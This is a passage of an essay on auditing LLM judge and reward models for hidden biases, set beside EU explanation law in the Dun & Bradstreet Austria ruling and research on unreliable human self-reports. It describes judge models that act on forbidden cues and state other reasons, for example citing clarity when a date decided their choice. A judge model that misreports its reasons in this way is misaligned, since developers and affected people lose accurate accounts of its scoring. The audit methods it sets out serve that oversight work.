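The fluency rubric asked for summaries without formatting problems, but the summaries were all in lower case, which Haldar and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to the low agreement. The judges may have applied the written criterion while the probes learned the experts' different one. In that case, replacing the scores with the probes' predictions would improve agreement with experts by departing from the rubric. The low agreement is therefore not enough to show that the judges detected fluent summaries and failed to report it.

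The features also differed between criteria by more than chance would explain, so these judges distinguished the criteria internally, even though the scores in the Arena-Hard Auto audit barely distinguished them. But automatically generated descriptions of Gemma's features mentioned numbers and code instead of qualities such as coherence, so an auditor could not use them to identify the judge's criteria.

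Mukherjee and Sitaram found that probes had no advantage on two benchmarks where judges graded one answer at a time against a rubric. They also distinguish whether a probe can decode information, whether changing the activations changes the verdict, and whether the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict. Their experiments establish only the first two. Haldar and colleagues likewise describe their evidence as correlational.

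### What an internal audit would have to demonstrate

A counterfactual test can already show that an unfavourable note lowers a score. Examining the judge's activations could help where such a test is difficult, such as when an auditor has no unaltered copy of an answer or when the forbidden feature is a tone that runs through the whole text. In those cases, it would matter whether the bias acts through the direction when the judge runs normally.

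Steering alone doesn't show that the judge normally uses these directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that steering may bypass the computation that would normally produce a pattern. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a successful steering direction as a control handle, and says further evidence is needed before treating it as a variable the model uses. Xu and colleagues claim only that their directions are sufficient to change scores, and say that other methods would have to test whether the judge normally uses them when scoring.

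One such test starts with the activations for an answer with a note, h_note, and for the same answer without it, h_clean. The auditor replaces only the part that lies along the direction v, which has length 1:

h′ = h_note − [(h_note − h_clean)·v]v.

If the score recovers, the note's effect normally passes through that direction. Unlike strong steering, this edit never pushes the judge further along the direction than a real answer would. A convincing audit of the forbidden note would need to show that:

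- adding the note lowers scores in the prompt and output format used for training;
- a direction fitted to some notes predicts the effect of differently worded notes on new questions;
- the replacement above removes most of the effect, while the same edit along random directions does not;
- the edit leaves the judge's penalties for factual errors unchanged.

Showing that a forbidden reason is absent is much harder than finding one. The search starts with biases that someone has already named, and Xu and colleagues took theirs from earlier studies of judges' behaviour. A bias may also not correspond to a single direction in the activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works less well when examples of a behaviour point in inconsistent directions. Stereotypes that reverse from one topic to another could cancel in the average,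 as they can in a label-swapping test. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that even a clear separation between two groups of activations may play no part in the model's computation. To estimate how much a search misses, an auditor could train copies of the judge with planted biases and count how many the search finds.

The choice of tool also affects which of a judge's components appear important. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked the components with a common shortcut and by the effect of disabling them, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31.

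This analysis requires the judge's weights. Xu and colleagues could measure GPT-4.1's biases from its scores but could not look for the corresponding directions in its activations. An open-weight judge is a poor substitute, because directions for the same bias in three open models had cosine similarities of only 0.47 to 0.62 after the researchers aligned the models' activations. Outsiders could audit the open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard this way, but they would need the developer's cooperation for most commercial judges.

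## The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling: what an explanation of an automated score must contain

Outsiders can't examine the inner workings of most commercial judge models without the developer's help, but in credit scoring, EU law can compel a company to explain a score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what that explanation must contain. The ruling concerns automated decisions about people and doesn't require developers to explain the scores that reward models or judge models give to another model's answers during training. It is still a useful example of a standard for explanations, because the Court had to decide what it takes to explain a score to someone who can't see how a company calculated it.

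### A ten-euro phone contract

A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her automatically, and the operator concluded that she could not be relied on to pay. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the decision. The company replied that anything it had not already told her was a protected trade secret.

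Dun & Bradstreet had told her very little. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it disclosed a score that indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the explanation was inadequate, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, even though the company had added nothing since.

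CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should receive at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the law required.

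### What the Court required and rejected

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Scholars had disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a full right to an explanation or only a narrow right to be informed, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital in the preamble, not in the articles.

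The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which data the company used. The main purpose is to let people exercise their rights to express their view of the decision and to contest it, since they cannot effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

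The Court held that neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because an ordinary person could not follow either one. An explanation is still required when the calculation is complex. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, meaning an account of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. It left that decision to the Vienna court.

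The Court also said that if the company's real assessment differed from the favourable score it had sent CK, the company had to explain the difference.

Under the ruling, a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held this incompatible with the GDPR because a country can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

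The judgment is less clear about whether an explanation must contain enough for CK to confirm that it describes the method the company really used, as the Vienna court had asked. The words "actually applied" mean that a false explanation doesn't comply, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list or say that CK must be able to check the explanation herself. She may have to rely on an authority or a court to find out whether the explanation is true.

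### How different data would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation can be accurate and still leave out something important. Suppose a company uses the invented formula

score = 45 + 5 × (years at current address, up to 6) + 20 if in work − 15 if in a flagged district,

and accepts anyone who scores at least 60. The first row shows an applicant whom the company refused, and the others show what would have happened with different data.

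| Years at address | In work | Flagged district | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | 35 | Refused |
| 6 | No | Yes | 60 | Accepted |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 55 | Refused |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 60 | Accepted |
| 1 | No | No | 50 | Refused |
| 1 | Yes | No | 70 | Accepted |

The company could truthfully tell the applicant that six years at the same address would have been enough, but that wouldn't help her much. It would be more useful to know that a job and one more year would also have been enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's 2017 point that an accurate account of a decision's causes doesn't give a person a meaningful explanation if she can't use it to contest, correct or object.

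The district is a worse problem. It lowers the applicant's score by 15 points and would decide the outcome if she had a job. But if an auditor changes only the district, the company refuses her both times, so the decisions don't reveal its effect. An auditor looking for a forbidden reason therefore needs the scores as well as the decisions, or has to change several facts together.

### Applying the standard to a learned scorer

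For a learned scorer, the hardest requirement to meet is that the explanation describe what the scorer "actually applied". A judge model's stated reasons or a rubric fitted to a reward model's scores may be readable without doing this. Publishing a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard, discloses exactly what the model applies, but by the Court's reasoning the weights are a complex formula and don't count as an explanation.

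A weighted checklist comes closer, because its arithmetic actually produces the score and people can read it, but someone would also have to explain the judge model's grades. Counterfactual explanations are also easier to produce for credit scores than for written answers. A credit file has separate fields, so a company can change only an applicant's years at an address, but it is rarely possible to change just one feature of a paragraph.

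The Court's approach to trade secrets would work well for judge models. A developer that won't publish its judge model could still let an independent auditor inspect the weights and rerun decisions in confidence. The rule about contradictions would also be useful when a developer's published rubric implies one ranking and the judge model's scores give another, because repeating the rubric would not be an adequate explanation.

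### Which decisions the law covers

The GDPR right applies to decisions a company makes solely by automated means, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU interpreted this broadly in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. But *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the provision does not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, unless the employee merely rubber-stamps it.

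Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. The system must be listed in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit assessment. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

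In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, postponing three sections of Chapter III until December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems. It did not change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions that were not yet in force and were not postponed apply from August 2, 2026. On that reading, Article 86 already applies.

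Article 86 may have little practical effect yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before Chapter III applies, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption would exclude many existing credit-scoring systems from Article 86 even after 2027. Courts have not settled either point. Separate changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

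### Whether people can report their own reasons

The GDPR right to an explanation does not always apply when a person makes the final decision. One possible justification is that people can explain their own decisions. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, and their results cast doubt on it.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

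In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across several word pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students rarely mentioned the words they had memorised. They said, for example, that Tide was well known or that their mother used it.

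Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their judgments. They infer a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. Similarly, in the hidden-label experiments, judge models gave clarity as the reason for choices that a date had changed.

In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks offer another interpretation of the stockings result. They argue that shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and switched to each new pair because it seemed at least as good as the one before. Position would then have affected the choice only through these comparisons, and the shoppers would have been partly right to say they had judged quality.

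Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this difficulty in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter gave participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

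In 354 such trials, participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13%. Detection was no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. The other participants explained a choice they had not made, with about as much detail and confidence as in explanations of real choices. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

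Choosing a face or stockings is trivial, so these figures don't measure how often a judge or loan officer misreports a reason. But the experiments show that a sincere, detailed explanation can be wrong, and that the person giving it may not be able to tell.

### What review adds to a person's own account

Institutions rarely rely on introspection alone. They require officials to record their reasons, let others question them, compare similar cases, allow appeals, and hold individuals responsible. These safeguards can expose a bad decision even when the person who made it can't say what caused it.

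A written record prevents officials from changing their reasons after a complaint, and can commit them to treating the next similar case in the same way. Developers can keep more complete records for a learned scorer, including the exact prompt, model version and grade for every answer. If they also keep the model, a reviewer can rerun the original decision, which is impossible with a person. But a judge model's written reason doesn't constrain its later verdicts, because its prompt normally doesn't include the earlier ones.

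Questioning can improve a person's account. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall step by step how they had decided. Participants then detected 80% of the switches, compared with 33% without this help. Questioning can also bring out documents and contradictions, and a witness who lies risks punishment. A judge model has no memory of making its decision, so an interviewer can't help it remember.

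Comparing similar cases works for both people and machines, but takes far more effort with people. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names assigned at random. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. The researchers found discrimination without asking any employer for a reason. But they usually sent only four résumés for each advertisement, which is too few to establish whether a particular employer discriminated.

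An auditor can run thousands of such comparisons on a single learned scorer. If changing the name reverses 2% of a judge model's verdicts, 5,000 cases would produce about 100 reversals, though some might be random.

Appeals are harder to reproduce, because a higher court has independent judgment and can overturn the decision. A developer could send disputed scores to a second judge model, but judge models share many of their errors, so a person should review at least some of the scores. In training, no person is being scored, so nobody appeals an unfair score. By the time a reviewer finds a mistake, the score may already have changed the model's parameters. Rescoring the stored answers takes little compute, but undoing the effect may require repeating part of the training.

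A learned scorer can't be held personally responsible for its scores. An official who ignores the rules can be disciplined, lose a licence or have to defend the decision in public, and knowing this may make the official more careful. Penalising a judge model during training changes its behaviour, but doesn't make it answerable to the people its scores affect. The GDPR places the duty to explain on the "controller", the organisation responsible for using the personal data, and the Court held that the complexity of the scoring did not relieve Dun & Bradstreet of that duty. For a reward model, the corresponding party would be the developer that chose it and trained another model on its scores.
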